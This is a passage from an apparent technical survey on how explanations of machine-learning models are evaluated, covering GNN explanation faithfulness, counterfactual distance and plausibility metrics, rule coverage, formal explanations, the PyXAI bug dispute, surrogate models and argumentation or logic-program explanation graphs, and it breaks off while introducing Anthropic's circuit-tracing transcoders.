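An increase from 70% to 77% would score 10. Zhang and colleagues used two artificial data sets of 750 graphs each and two sets of real molecules, with 4,592 and 1,946 graphs. They divided each data set into four ranges of a property, trained on one range and tested on the others. They trained 11,200 models across eight explanation methods, four GNN designs and repeated runs.

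The first test used the known explanations. With one GNN design, the reported scores ranged from 0.01 to 10.58. Each is the largest improvement across the unfamiliar ranges, so a typical improvement may be smaller. With another design, GIN, guidance from the known explanations reduced accuracy in two of the four ranges on one set of molecules.

Many explanation methods scored exactly 0 on the artificial graphs with planted triangles. Their most common pattern was a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so step 2 marked every node and the penalty had no effect. A zero therefore reflects both the quality of the explanations and how the procedure extracts patterns.

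Like ROAR, EGS tests newly trained networks instead of the original one, so it does not measure soundness. An explanation that correctly identifies an accidental feature the original network relies on should therefore get a poor EGS. This makes EGS suitable for a chemist searching for the cause of a property, but not for an auditor looking for faults in the network.

### Why the shortest explanation can have zero faithfulness

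There is another obstacle besides off-distribution inputs. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves that a minimal subgraph can fail a faithfulness test even when the model follows a simple rule on every possible graph.

They define a *trivial explanation* of the label that a model g gives to a graph G as a subgraph R for which

- g(R) = g(G), so R alone receives the same label
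- no smaller subgraph of G receives that label

Trivial explanations best satisfy the training objectives of several popular self-explainable GNNs, according to a proof that assumes perfect accuracy and a network that either fully keeps or fully drops each edge.

A *prime implicant* explanation gives a stronger guarantee. The label must stay the same for R and for every graph between R and G, so adding back any of the missing pieces cannot change it. No smaller part of R may have this property.

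To measure faithfulness, let s be the probability that the label changes when the tester randomly alters the graph outside R, and n the probability that it changes when the tester alters R itself. Then

Suf = e^(−s)

Nec = 1 − e^(−n)

Faith = 2 × Suf × Nec / (Suf + Nec)

Faith is a harmonic mean, so it is 0 whenever Nec is 0. By the theorem, trivial explanations have a Faith of 0 on some tasks.

The proof uses a model that labels a graph positive if it has at least one edge. Take a triangle. Any one of its edges is a trivial explanation, and also a prime implicant, because a graph that contains this edge is always positive. But deleting the edge leaves two others, so the label never changes. Suppose the tester deletes a random non-empty set of the explanation's edges, with every set equally likely:

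| Explanation | Suf | Nec | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two edges | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All three edges | 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Only the full triangle scores above 0, because one of the seven possible deletions removes every edge. Its score is still low, partly because the formula limits Nec to 0.63 and Faith to 0.77.

Azzolin and colleagues also prove that Suf is at its maximum exactly when the explanation contains a prime implicant, and that Nec is above 0 only when the explanation overlaps every prime implicant in the graph. The bird classifier raised the same problem, because either the wing patch or the beak patch was enough for it.

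Suppose a model labels a molecule mutagenic whenever it contains a nitro group. TNT has three nitro groups, each with two nitrogen–oxygen bonds. An explanation made up of one group's two bonds guarantees the label, but its Nec is 0 because the other two groups remain when it is removed. An explanation with maximum Suf and a Nec above 0 needs at least four bonds (both from one group and one from each of the others). Each additional nitro group would add at least one more bond to the explanation, even though the model's rule would stay the same.

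Shortness and faithfulness therefore conflict when several separate parts of a graph could each produce the label. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens in practice. If the rule requires a graph to contain a certain shape, and that shape occurs only once, the smallest explanation is both sufficient and necessary.

Trivial explanations can also fail to distinguish one model from another. For example, whenever the rules "at least one edge" and "no node without an edge" both label a graph positive, any single edge is a trivial explanation for both. Their prime implicants can differ. On a triangle, one edge is enough for the first rule, but the second needs two, because a graph with one edge and an unconnected third node would be negative.

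*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) handles the conflict by letting users set weights for fidelity, interpretability and stability, which at least makes the compromise explicit. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) leaves sparsity out of its evaluation because rewarding short explanations can favour ones that omit critical features. A tester could also ask for two subgraphs, the smallest that guarantees the label and the smallest whose removal changes it. For TNT, the first would be one complete nitro group, and the second would be one bond from each of the three nitro groups.

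## Distance and coverage: counterfactuals and rules outside tables

Removal tests keep or delete parts of one input. A counterfactual supplies a second input and a rule describes a set of inputs, so a tester also needs a distance between inputs and a way to measure how many inputs a rule covers. The lender's table made both easy because every applicant had an income and a debt in the same currency.

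The lender example introduced three measures for counterfactuals: validity, proximity and sparsity. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the changed input the target label or, when the output is a number, a value in the target range. A fourth measure is plausibility, or how closely the changed input resembles real data. On a table, testers often measure it as the average distance to the nearest few training rows, which would count against an applicant who earns 500 and owes nothing. For rules, the counterpart of validity is precision, the share of covered inputs that get the label the rule predicts. The rule "Income below 60 means refusal" had 60% coverage and 83% precision.

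### The nearest image with another label

Suppose a classifier scores a photograph of 50,176 pixels by multiplying each pixel's brightness, which ranges from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. It labels the photograph "bird" if the score is above 0, and this photograph scores 1.5. A tester changes every pixel's brightness by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by 50,176 × 0.01 / 255 = 1.97, to −0.47, so the label changes even though nobody could see the difference. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

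Suppose that repainting the wing also changes the label. Two of the usual measures prefer the invisible change:

| Change | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 1/255 | 197 | 0.88 | 50,176 |
| 2,000 wing pixels by 0.3 each | 600 | 13.4 | 2,000 |

The repainted wing scores better on sparsity, but sparsity isn't a reliable safeguard, because switching as few as 151 scattered pixels between black and white could also change the label.

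The adversarial example accurately reflects the model's behavior, so it gets a perfect score on a soundness metric based on validity. It would be useful to someone testing how easily the model can be fooled, but it doesn't show what the model has learned about how birds look.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) reports a non-adversarial rate alongside the flip rate, which is the share of attempts that change the label. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) computes the non-adversarial rate by retraining the model and measuring the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the retrained model's label. If 90 of 100 attempts succeed and 60 of those also work on the retrained model, the flip rate is 90% and the non-adversarial rate is 67%. This method requires an extra training run, and it can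 misclassify counterfactuals. If the original model depends on a quirk that the retrained one didn't learn, a counterfactual that exposes the quirk counts as adversarial. Some adversarial changes work on several models, so they count as non-adversarial.

For plausibility, the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image network, usually Inception-V3, converts each picture into a list of features. As *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) gives it,

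FID = ‖μ_F − μ_CF‖² + Tr(Σ_F + Σ_CF − 2√(Σ_F Σ_CF))

where μ and Σ are the means and covariances of the features for the originals (F) and the counterfactuals (CF), and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. FID describes a whole set of images, so one absurd picture among thousands barely affects it.

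Adversarial examples also do well on FID, because they are almost identical to real photographs. As a partial remedy, the same paper splits the images in half and compares the originals in each half with the counterfactuals from the other, so that no picture is compared with its own edited copy. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains detectors of faked images, identifies a more basic problem, which is that neither a lower nor a higher FID is simply better. An FID of zero means that the method edited nothing, and a very large one means that it destroyed the picture. The paper therefore runs each method at many editing strengths and plots FID against COUT, a score for how quickly the prediction shifts to the target label as the edited pixels are inserted into the original. The better method has the higher COUT at the same FID. This is fairer than comparing single scores, but it requires many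 more runs.

FID values from different papers are hard to compare unless the papers use the same protocol. *CounterFlow* (2026), for example, measures FID against the images of one class, and the smaller sample raises the values.

To measure proximity, *DocVCE* (2025), which explains classifiers of scanned documents, reports pixel distances and LPIPS, a distance between the features a neural network computes for two images. Such networks are usually trained on ordinary photographs, so LPIPS may miss a changed digit on an invoice. To measure sparsity, *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design* counts changes in 40 recognisable face attributes, such as glasses or a smile, rather than changed pixels. This requires a list of attributes and a second model to detect them.

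### Distance in text, time series and graphs

Testers often measure how far a counterfactual text is from the original by counting the words inserted, deleted or replaced. This count doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" from "The plot is not dull" is one edit but reverses the meaning, while "Nothing about the story drags" shares almost no words with the original and means much the same.

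Edit counts also don't distinguish between the kinds of change a model responds to. Suppose a classifier of film reviews switches from positive to negative when "a good film" becomes "a bad film", and also when it becomes "a good movie". Both counterfactuals are valid and one edit away. Any reader would agree with the first switch, but the second reveals a fault in the classifier because replacing "film" with "movie" doesn't make the review negative.

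A common substitute is to compare sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. But opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings can also be close. Testers can measure plausibility by the probability that a language model gives the edited text. This screens out garbled sentences but favours common phrases, and the score depends on the model used.

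In a time series, a small delay can look like a large change. Moving the pulse in 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 one step later gives 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0. Compared reading by reading, the two series differ by 4 in two places, for a total distance of 8. Erasing the pulse gives a distance of only 4, so a search for the nearest counterfactual would delete a heartbeat rather than delay it slightly.

Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses the time axis to line up matching readings before it adds up the differences, so a delayed pulse is at a distance of 0 from the original. That is a poor result if the model raised an alarm because the pulse came late. The standard algorithm is also slow, taking about 250,000 steps to compare two series of 500 readings.

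Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, avoid inventing readings at all. Their main example is a supercomputer that records 199 measurements over time, such as free memory. To explain why a model diagnosed a fault, they take a real recording with the target label and swap whole series from it into the recording under study. The search minimises

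L = (1 − p)² + λ × (number of series swapped)

where p is the model's probability for the target label and λ sets the penalty for each swap. In practice, they aim for a p of 0.95 and don't penalise the first three swaps. Every series in the result is real, but the combination need not be, since free memory from one run may not fit the memory use of another. The explanation also doesn't show which part of a series mattered. And they choose the recordings to borrow from by straight-line distance, which is sensitive to delays.

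For graphs, the equivalent of counting changed words is graph edit distance, the smallest number of nodes and edges to add, delete or relabel to turn one graph into another. Computing it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. A graph can also be close to the original but impossible. Adding a fifth bond to a carbon atom is a single edit, but the resulting molecule can't normally exist. Checking each atom's number of bonds catches this error, though some molecules that pass are unstable or impossible to make.

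The edit count can also be high for a change that chemists treat as one standard step. For example, turning a nitro group into an amino group takes at least four edits, because it removes two oxygen atoms and their bonds. Chemists often compare fingerprints instead, which list the small structures that a molecule contains. If two molecules contain 20 and 22 structures and share 18, they have 24 distinct structures between them, so their similarity is 18 / 24 = 0.75. Fingerprints leave out some detail, so different molecules can have the same fingerprint.

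### Rules about pixels, words and concepts

A rule needs conditions that other inputs can meet. "Pixel 30,101 has a brightness of 137" holds for roughly one image in 256, and a rule precise enough to identify a bird would need many such conditions. Even if two photographs met the same condition, the pixel might show a wing in one and sky in the other. Word positions have the same problem. If "superb" appears once in one review in 100, and reviews are 200 words long, "the review contains 'superb'" covers one review in 100, while "word 57 is 'superb'" covers about one in 20,000.

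In tabular data, a rule that uses intervals can cover more cases than one that uses exact values. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues describe a model that predicts a high risk of disease for people aged at least 60 who weigh at least 80 kg. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kg, a rule with exact values does not apply to someone who weighs 86 kg. The widest correct rule covers ages 60 to 80 and weights 80 to 150 kg.

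They define coverage in two ways. With ages from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150, the rule covers 20/60 × 70/100 = 23% of the space of possible values. The alternative uses the share of training data in each interval. If only 10% of the people in the data are 60 or over and half weigh at least 80 kg, coverage is 5%. (Multiplying the shares treats age and weight as independent.)

On images, the first definition is nearly useless. A rule that lets each of the 50,176 pixels vary over 99% of its range covers only about 10⁻²¹⁹ of the space, and nearly all of that space is noise that no camera would record.

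Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, made rules usable on images and text by having each rule require certain superpixels or words to be present. The method generates altered copies of the input and looks for a rule with high estimated precision, such as 95%, and the widest possible coverage.

This also changes what coverage means. If a photograph has ten superpixels and each altered copy keeps each one with probability 1/2, a rule that requires two of them covers 25% of the copies. It covers no other photograph, because those superpixels exist only in this one. So the 25% isn't comparable with the 60% of applicants that the rule "income below 60 means refusal" covered. A rule that requires a word can apply to other texts, but its precision on them may differ from its precision on altered copies.

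Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, object that rules of this kind can fit inputs with opposite labels. In their example, a bank cites the same age and income ranges to explain refusing one customer and approving another. They cite studies that found similar conflicts in up to 99.7% of cases for some data sets and models. A rule with a stated precision of 95% allows for some exceptions, so a conflict alone doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, but it does show that the rule can't explain why these two customers got different answers.

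A condition on a concept, such as "a wing is visible", can cover many photographs, but the tester then needs a wing detector, whose mistakes affect both precision and coverage. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues instead state conditions on the parts of training images that a network has learned and compares with each new image. Their rules are partly claims about steps inside the model, which input-output explanations normally don't include.

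### Completeness without a list of inputs

Completeness in the Singh framework concerns every possible input, but a tester can't check them all. There are about 10^120,836 possible greyscale images of this size alone, and texts have no fixed length. A tester can instead check a random sample. If a method succeeds on all 10,000 images in a sample, its failure rate on images drawn the same way is probably below 0.03%, but this figure doesn't apply to other kinds of images.

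Without other constraints, a method can also achieve completeness by returning a training example with the target label for every request. Ates and colleagues guarantee a solution in much this way, since replacing every series in the input with those from a training recording reproduces that recording. A completeness score is therefore informative only alongside limits on distance or on which features may change.

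Formal methods use proof instead of sampling to check an explanation. They translate the model into logic and use a solver to check whether any input contradicts the explanation. This works for models built from decision trees because the trees' thresholds divide each numerical feature into a finite number of intervals, and moving a value within its interval doesn't change the model's output.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use such proofs to make a counterfactual cover more than one input. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), changing x₂ to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. Their explanation adds that x₁ must stay at 1 and that x₃ may take any value, so it guarantees the new output for two inputs instead of one.

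On 21 tables, the method explained all 3,755 predictions of tree-based models, in 2.1 seconds on average. Listing every nearest counterfactual instead hit a five-minute limit in 428 cases, and one of the completed lists had 17,697 entries. The explanations changed about two features on average but required about eight more to stay fixed. The method also worked on neural networks, but these had at most 1,121 parameters, and image classifiers often have millions.

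Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, sees no clear progress since 2019 in computing unrestricted formal explanations for complex neural networks. Researchers have turned to guarantees that hold only within a set distance of the input. For images, this again raises the problem of choosing a distance, and a small distance may cover only images that look identical to the input.

### Nine axioms and five types of counterfactual

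Amgoud and Cooper approach completeness from the other side and ask which guarantees a counterfactual method can combine. They assume a finite number of features, each with a finite number of values. An explanation is a set of values, and they consider nine axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | every input gets at least one explanation |
| Non-Triviality | no explanation is empty |
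| Equivalence | inputs with the same label get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | the explanation lists only values the input already has |
| Coreness | it lists only values shared by all inputs with that label |
| Sceptical Validity | changing all the listed values, to anything else, changes the label |
| Novelty | it lists only values the input doesn't have |
| Strong Validity | every input with the listed values has a different label |
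| Weak Validity | putting the listed values into the input changes its label |

They prove that no method can satisfy any of these seven combinations:

- Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness
- Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
- Success, Novelty and Strong Validity
- Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
- Success, Feasibility and Weak Validity
- Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
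- Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

Success, which is close to completeness in the Singh framework, appears in all seven conflicts. Feasibility allows only values that the input already has, and putting those into the input changes nothing, so Weak Validity fails. Novelty and Strong Validity conflict in the case of a lamp that is on when exactly one of two switches is up. If both switches are down, raising the left one turns the lamp on, but "left switch up" doesn't guarantee light, because the lamp is off when both are up. No set of new values guarantees a change, so a method that must satisfy both axioms cannot return an explanation.

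Amgoud and Cooper show that the axioms lead to five types of counterfactual. Their example is a model that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

For a mild day and a friend who likes climbing, the model chooses the mountain. These single values explain how to avoid that choice:

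| Type | What it requires | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | every mountain trip has the value | none |
| Sceptical necessary reason | any change to the value changes this outing | mild; climbing |
| Global sufficient reason | no mountain trip has the value | hot; reading |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | as above, and the value is new to this input | hot; reading |
| Credulous sufficient reason | the new value changes this outing | hot; reading; freezing; skiing |

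The two types with identical entries differ for combinations. "Freezing and climbing" always rules out the mountain, but it isn't a sceptical reason here because the friend already likes climbing.

A credulous reason such as "freezing" guarantees little. When it is freezing, this friend goes to the cinema, but a skier would still go to the mountain. Amgoud and Cooper prove that nearly all existing methods, including those that search for the closest input, produce credulous reasons. The usual validity metric checks only Weak Validity, so it gives "freezing" and "hot" the same perfect score, even though "hot" rules out the mountain for everyone.

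They argue that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people best because they are short and cover every alternative value at once. This advantage doesn't transfer to raw images, because whether a necessary reason exists depends on the unit used as a feature. Darkening each pixel of a wing by one step changes all its values but leaves the wing visible, so the label stays the same and the wing fails Sceptical Validity. If the features are instead superpixels that are either present or absent, each has only one alternative value, and the wing can qualify.

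### The dispute over PyXAI

Formal definitions don't prevent disagreement about whether an explanation is correct. PyXAI is a software library that explains decision trees and models built from many of them. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues say that its explanations are faithful because it computes them from the model itself. Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the library in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025) and reported many incorrect explanations. Some did not guarantee the prediction, and many more included unnecessary features.

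PyXAI's developers concede one bug in their reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. The software mishandled ties when the trees in a random forest voted on a label. This sometimes produced wrong explanations, though apparently not often, and the developers have fixed it. They attribute most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions.

The critics' explanations list features and fix each at the input's exact value. PyXAI's explanations list conditions that appear in the trees, such as A > 5. The reply gives an example in which a model approves a medicine if

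(A > 5 and A ≤ 30) or (A > 5 and not B)

where A is the patient's age and B records a vaccination. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, the critics' definition allows one minimal explanation, A = 25. PyXAI gives two: "A > 5 and A ≤ 30", and "A > 5 and not B". The critics count the latter as redundant because it mentions B when A alone would be enough. PyXAI's developers reply that it covers unvaccinated patients of 40, whom A = 25 does not.

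They make a similar point about contrastive explanations, which identify what to change. Under the critics' definition, the answer is only A, but changing A from 25 to 26 has no effect. PyXAI specifies either A ≤ 5, or A > 30 together with vaccination.

In the critics' defense, their definition is common in the field, and a formal guarantee is of little use if the software has bugs. Marques-Silva still cites the 2025 paper as evidence of such bugs. He also notes that explanations can use comparisons other than equality, and he, Izza and Ignatiev use intervals in their work on general explanations. That work still requires a minimal set of features, so "A > 5 and not B" would not qualify there either.

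The difference in definitions can account for redundant explanations, but not for explanations that fail to guarantee the label. If "A > 5 and A ≤ 30" guarantees the label, then A = 25 does too, because 25 meets both conditions. Any explanation whose features fail the critics' test of sufficiency is therefore also wrong under PyXAI's definition, and the tie bug produced errors of this kind. According to the reply, some contrastive explanations were faulty because the tests left out the domain theory, the facts that connect conditions, such as that A > 30 implies A > 5. If so, the method is correct when a user includes those facts but can give a false explanation when the user omits them.

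### Comparing the metrics with human ratings

A counterfactual can be correct under every definition and still seem unhelpful. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (March 2026) compared seven metrics with people's ratings, using three tables on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Their generator found valid counterfactuals for only 991 of 2,108 test rows, so its coverage was far from complete even on ordinary tables.

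The researchers selected 85 of the valid counterfactuals, and 167 participants rated them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings, which they averaged into one quality score. The metrics included sparsity, proximity and distance to the training data. Another, which they call completeness, is the share of the total SHAP score of the five most important features that comes from features the counterfactual changed.

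Over all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with quality, at 0.31. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. The trust score compares a counterfactual's distance from training rows that have the target label with its distance from rows that have other labels.

These averages hide opposite patterns. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity and two other metrics had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with several ratings, which the researchers interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, diversity, completeness and the trust score had correlations of 0.37 to 0.52, which they interpret as a preference for fuller explanations. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely no), so both interpretations hold only if the researchers reversed the scale before calculating the correlations. The heart-disease table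 showed no significant correlations.

Combining metrics didn't help much. The researchers trained five kinds of model to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of metrics. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Random forests did best, with a mean R² of −0.47. The example the researchers examine most closely is satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations. The best combination there used three metrics and reached an R² of 0.33, and adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

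With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per table, Liedeker and colleagues could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more. They also used a single generator and lay participants. Their results are good evidence against using these metrics as a general substitute for human ratings, but weaker correlations remain possible. Domnich (2025), in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, instead trains language models on ratings from over 200 people to predict how others would judge an explanation. Neither approach tests soundness. Liedeker and colleagues showed participants only valid counterfactuals, so their study could not show whether people would notice a false one.

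## Explanations that are themselves graphs or models

A surrogate model is a model simple enough to read that a developer trains to imitate the original model and then offers as the explanation. A common choice is a decision tree, which reaches a label through a short series of yes-or-no questions. Testers usually score surrogates by fidelity, which here means the share of a stated set of inputs on which the surrogate and the original model give the same output.

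### A tree that asks the wrong question

Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone with a debt of at least 20 and ignores everything else. A developer trains a decision tree on 100 past applicants to imitate the model. People with large debts tend to have more credit cards, and the resulting tree has a single split, on whether the applicant has three or more cards.

| Debt at least 20 | Three or more cards | Applicants | Model | Tree |
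|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 48 | refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | 2 | refuse | approve |
| no | yes | 3 | approve | refuse |
| no | no | 47 | approve | approve |

The tree agrees with the model on 95 of the 100 applicants, although the tree uses the number of cards, which the model does not use. The tree is good for predicting decisions about similar applicants, but an applicant who cancels a card because of it will still be refused.

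A tester can expose the mistake by switching each applicant's answer to the card question and keeping the debt the same. The tree's output changes for all 100 applicants and the model's for none, so agreement drops from 95 applicants to 5. A fidelity score means little without a description of the inputs used to measure it. The score also depends on the mix of labels. If a model approves 95 of 100 applicants, a tree with no splits that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95%.

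A global surrogate, which approximates the whole model, gives an output for every input. In a decision tree, for example, every applicant reaches a leaf. The surrogate therefore meets the Singh framework's completeness requirement automatically, and only its soundness is left to check. For the lender that scores income − 2 × debt, sound rules could not cover every applicant. A tree that splits on one column at a time covers them all, but it must get the lender's decision wrong for some applicants near the slanted boundary.

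### No single right surrogate

Suppose five of the 100 applicants have debts between 20 and 22. A tree that refuses anyone with a debt of at least 22 also has a fidelity of 95%, but most people would consider it a much better explanation than the one about credit cards, because it uses the right feature with a slightly wrong threshold.

Different decision trees can explain the same model with perfect fidelity. If a model rejects applicants who have both a large debt and a low income, one tree can test debt first and another can test income first. Both match the model on every possible input, so both are sound as explanations of its input-output behavior. A reader would be wrong only to assume that the model checks debt and income in the same order as the tree, or that the feature tested first matters most.

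### Local surrogates and their neighbourhoods

A local surrogate, such as LIME's linear model, approximates the original model only near one input. Its fit depends on how much the altered copies used to train it differ from that input.

The lender whose score drops by 20 points between debts of 10 and 12 shows how much this matters. Suppose the score is 30 up to a debt of 10 and 10 from a debt of 12 onwards, and approval requires 20. For an applicant with a debt of 15, a tester could try two neighbourhoods:

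| Debts sampled | Model's scores | Best straight line | Labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 15, 16 | 10, 10, 10 | flat at 10 | 3 of 3 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 30, 30, 10, 10, 10 | falls by 1.2 per thousand of debt | 5 of 5 |

Both lines have perfect fidelity on their own samples, but debt has no influence in one and a steady influence in the other. The sloping line is also a bad basis for advice, because it reaches 20 at a debt of about 13.3, where the lender's actual score is still 10.

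*To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduces LEAF, a software framework that measures such problems for LIME and SHAP. It scores local fidelity by comparing labels across a sampled neighbourhood, and it acknowledges that this favours methods like LIME, which fit their line to the same kind of sample. Its other measures include:

- **Local concordance** compares the two models on the original input alone, after the explanation has dropped all but its top few features. It is 1 minus the absolute difference between their outputs, with a minimum of 0. SHAP's scores add up to the model's output only if every feature stays. If a model outputs 0.9 and SHAP splits this into a baseline of 0.5 and contributions of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, keeping only the largest contribution gives 0.75, and the concordance falls to 0.85.
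- **Reiteration similarity** checks whether repeated runs on one input select the same features. If one run selects income, debt and age and another selects income, debt and housing, they share two features out of four and score 0.5. LIME samples at random, and the model-agnostic version of SHAP also does so by default when there are more than 11 features.
- **Prescriptivity** measures how well the explanation works as a recipe for changing the label, the test that the sloping line failed.

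In engineering, a "surrogate" is usually a fast emulator that learns to reproduce the results of a slow simulation. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from the readable proxy used in explainable AI in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*. The emulator is often opaque itself. Engineers use global sensitivity analysis to find the emulator's dominant variables and check that they make physical sense, then use attributions to study individual cases such as a failure or an optimal design. Palar and colleagues warn that standard explanation methods perform poorly on the highly correlated inputs common in this work.

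Explaining a simulation through an emulator puts two approximations between the explanation and the simulation, so the explanation's fidelity to the emulator doesn't establish its fidelity to the simulation. Suppose each output is either "safe" or "unsafe", a readable tree agrees with the emulator on 95% of designs, and the emulator agrees with the simulation on 95%. The tree could agree with the simulation on anywhere from 90% to 100% of designs, depending on how much the two sets of errors overlap.

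### Arguments for and against a decision

An explanation can also be a graph, even when the model's input is a table row. In an argumentation graph, the nodes are arguments and the edges show which of them support or attack a conclusion. For example, "high income" might support the conclusion "approve", and "low income" might attack it.

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Correctness and Completeness in Argumentative Explainable AI*, check an explanation graph for reinforcement, which means that a supporter should raise the model's confidence in the conclusion and an attacker should lower it. A graph with no edges passes this test because it has no supporters or attackers to check. Potyka and colleagues therefore pair correctness, meaning that every influence in the graph is real, with completeness, meaning that the graph includes all the real influences.

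The two can conflict when features act jointly. Suppose a model's confidence in approval is as follows:

| | No degree | University degree |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| High income | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An edge from "university degree" to "approve" is wrong for applicants with high incomes, because the degree doesn't affect whether they are approved. Deleting the edge makes the graph correct but omits the degree's large effect on everyone else. Potyka and colleagues suggest combining the features into one argument, "university degree and not high income", which supports approval compared with having neither a degree nor a high income.

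A feature can also push a prediction in both directions, depending on its value. If a very low or very high body mass index is a sign of a weak immune system but a moderate one is not, a single node for the index can be neither a supporter nor an attacker. Splitting the index into ranges solves this. But each repair adds nodes, and a person can't follow a graph with too many of them. They conjecture that a plain graph, with one argument per feature value, can be both correct and complete only for "strongly monotonic" classifiers, roughly those in which each feature always pushes the prediction the same way.

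This completeness concerns what a single explanation leaves out, as in Li and colleagues' metric for images. In the Singh framework, a method that returned an empty graph for every applicant would count as complete. It would also count as sound, because no graph would contain a false statement. The definition used by Potyka and colleagues rules out such a method.

### Explanation graphs for logic programs

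Researchers have proved soundness and completeness for explanations of logic programs. In answer set programming, a program is a list of if-then rules, and a solver finds answer sets, which are sets of statements that satisfy the rules and include no unsupported statements. *Explanation Graphs for Stable Models of Labelled Logic Programs* (Cabalar and Muñiz, 2023) defines an explanation graph with one node for each true statement. Each node carries the label of a rule that produced the statement, and arrows lead to it from the statements that rule required. The graph may not contain a cycle or use the same rule for two statements.

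Their tool, xclingo 2.0, translates the original program into a second one whose answer sets encode explanation graphs. The soundness theorem guarantees that the second program produces only graphs that meet the definition of an explanation graph, and the completeness theorem guarantees that it can produce all of them. Both theorems are about the tool's list of graphs. A separate theorem, that every answer set has at least one explanation graph, corresponds to completeness in the Singh framework.

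Every answer set has an explanation graph, but for some programs, a well-formed explanation graph can also exist for a set the program would never output. For example, given the two rules "a or b" and "a or c", the set {a, b} has an explanation graph in which b comes from the first rule and a from the second. But {a, b} isn't an answer set, because a alone satisfies both rules.

A complete list may also be too long to use. In one of Cabalar and Muñiz's examples, a signal to fire passes along a row of hills. Each hill has two riflemen, and a shot from either alerts the captain on the next hill. With ten hills, 31 statements are true and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 explanation graphs, one for each way of choosing a rifleman on every hill. Users can choose how many graphs the tool generates and hide uninteresting nodes. Hiding b in the chain a → b → c leaves a → c, even though no rule derives c directly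 from a, so the remaining arrow means only that a led to c somehow.

### Why edges need their own test

An arrow between two intermediate statements is a claim about how the program reached its output, and comparing outputs may never test it. Suppose two lenders use these rules:

- Lender A: a large debt means high risk, and high risk means refusal.
- Lender B: a large debt means high risk, and a large debt means refusal.

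Lender A and Lender B refuse the same applicants and label the same ones high risk. The graph "debt → risk → refusal" is correct for Lender A and wrong for Lender B, but no choice of applicants would reveal the difference. To find it, the tester has to switch off the internal "high risk" label while leaving the debt large. Lender A then approves the applicant, but Lender B still refuses.

Cabalar and Muñiz can prove that their arrows are right because the system's rules are written down, but a neural network has no such written rules. In *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, Albini, Rago and colleagues define "descriptive accuracy" as the requirement that an explanation's contents correspond to the system's internal workings. This is stricter than input-output correctness, and the most ambitious attempts to meet it concern language models.

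### Anthropic's replacement models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic draw graphs of the steps inside a language model. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. Single neurons in an MLP often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a more readable substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units are called "features", a word also used for parts of the input, but here they are patterns inside the network, such as one that becomes active when Texas is relevant.

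If x(ℓ) is the information available at layer ℓ, the transcoder computes

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), for k from 1 to ℓ

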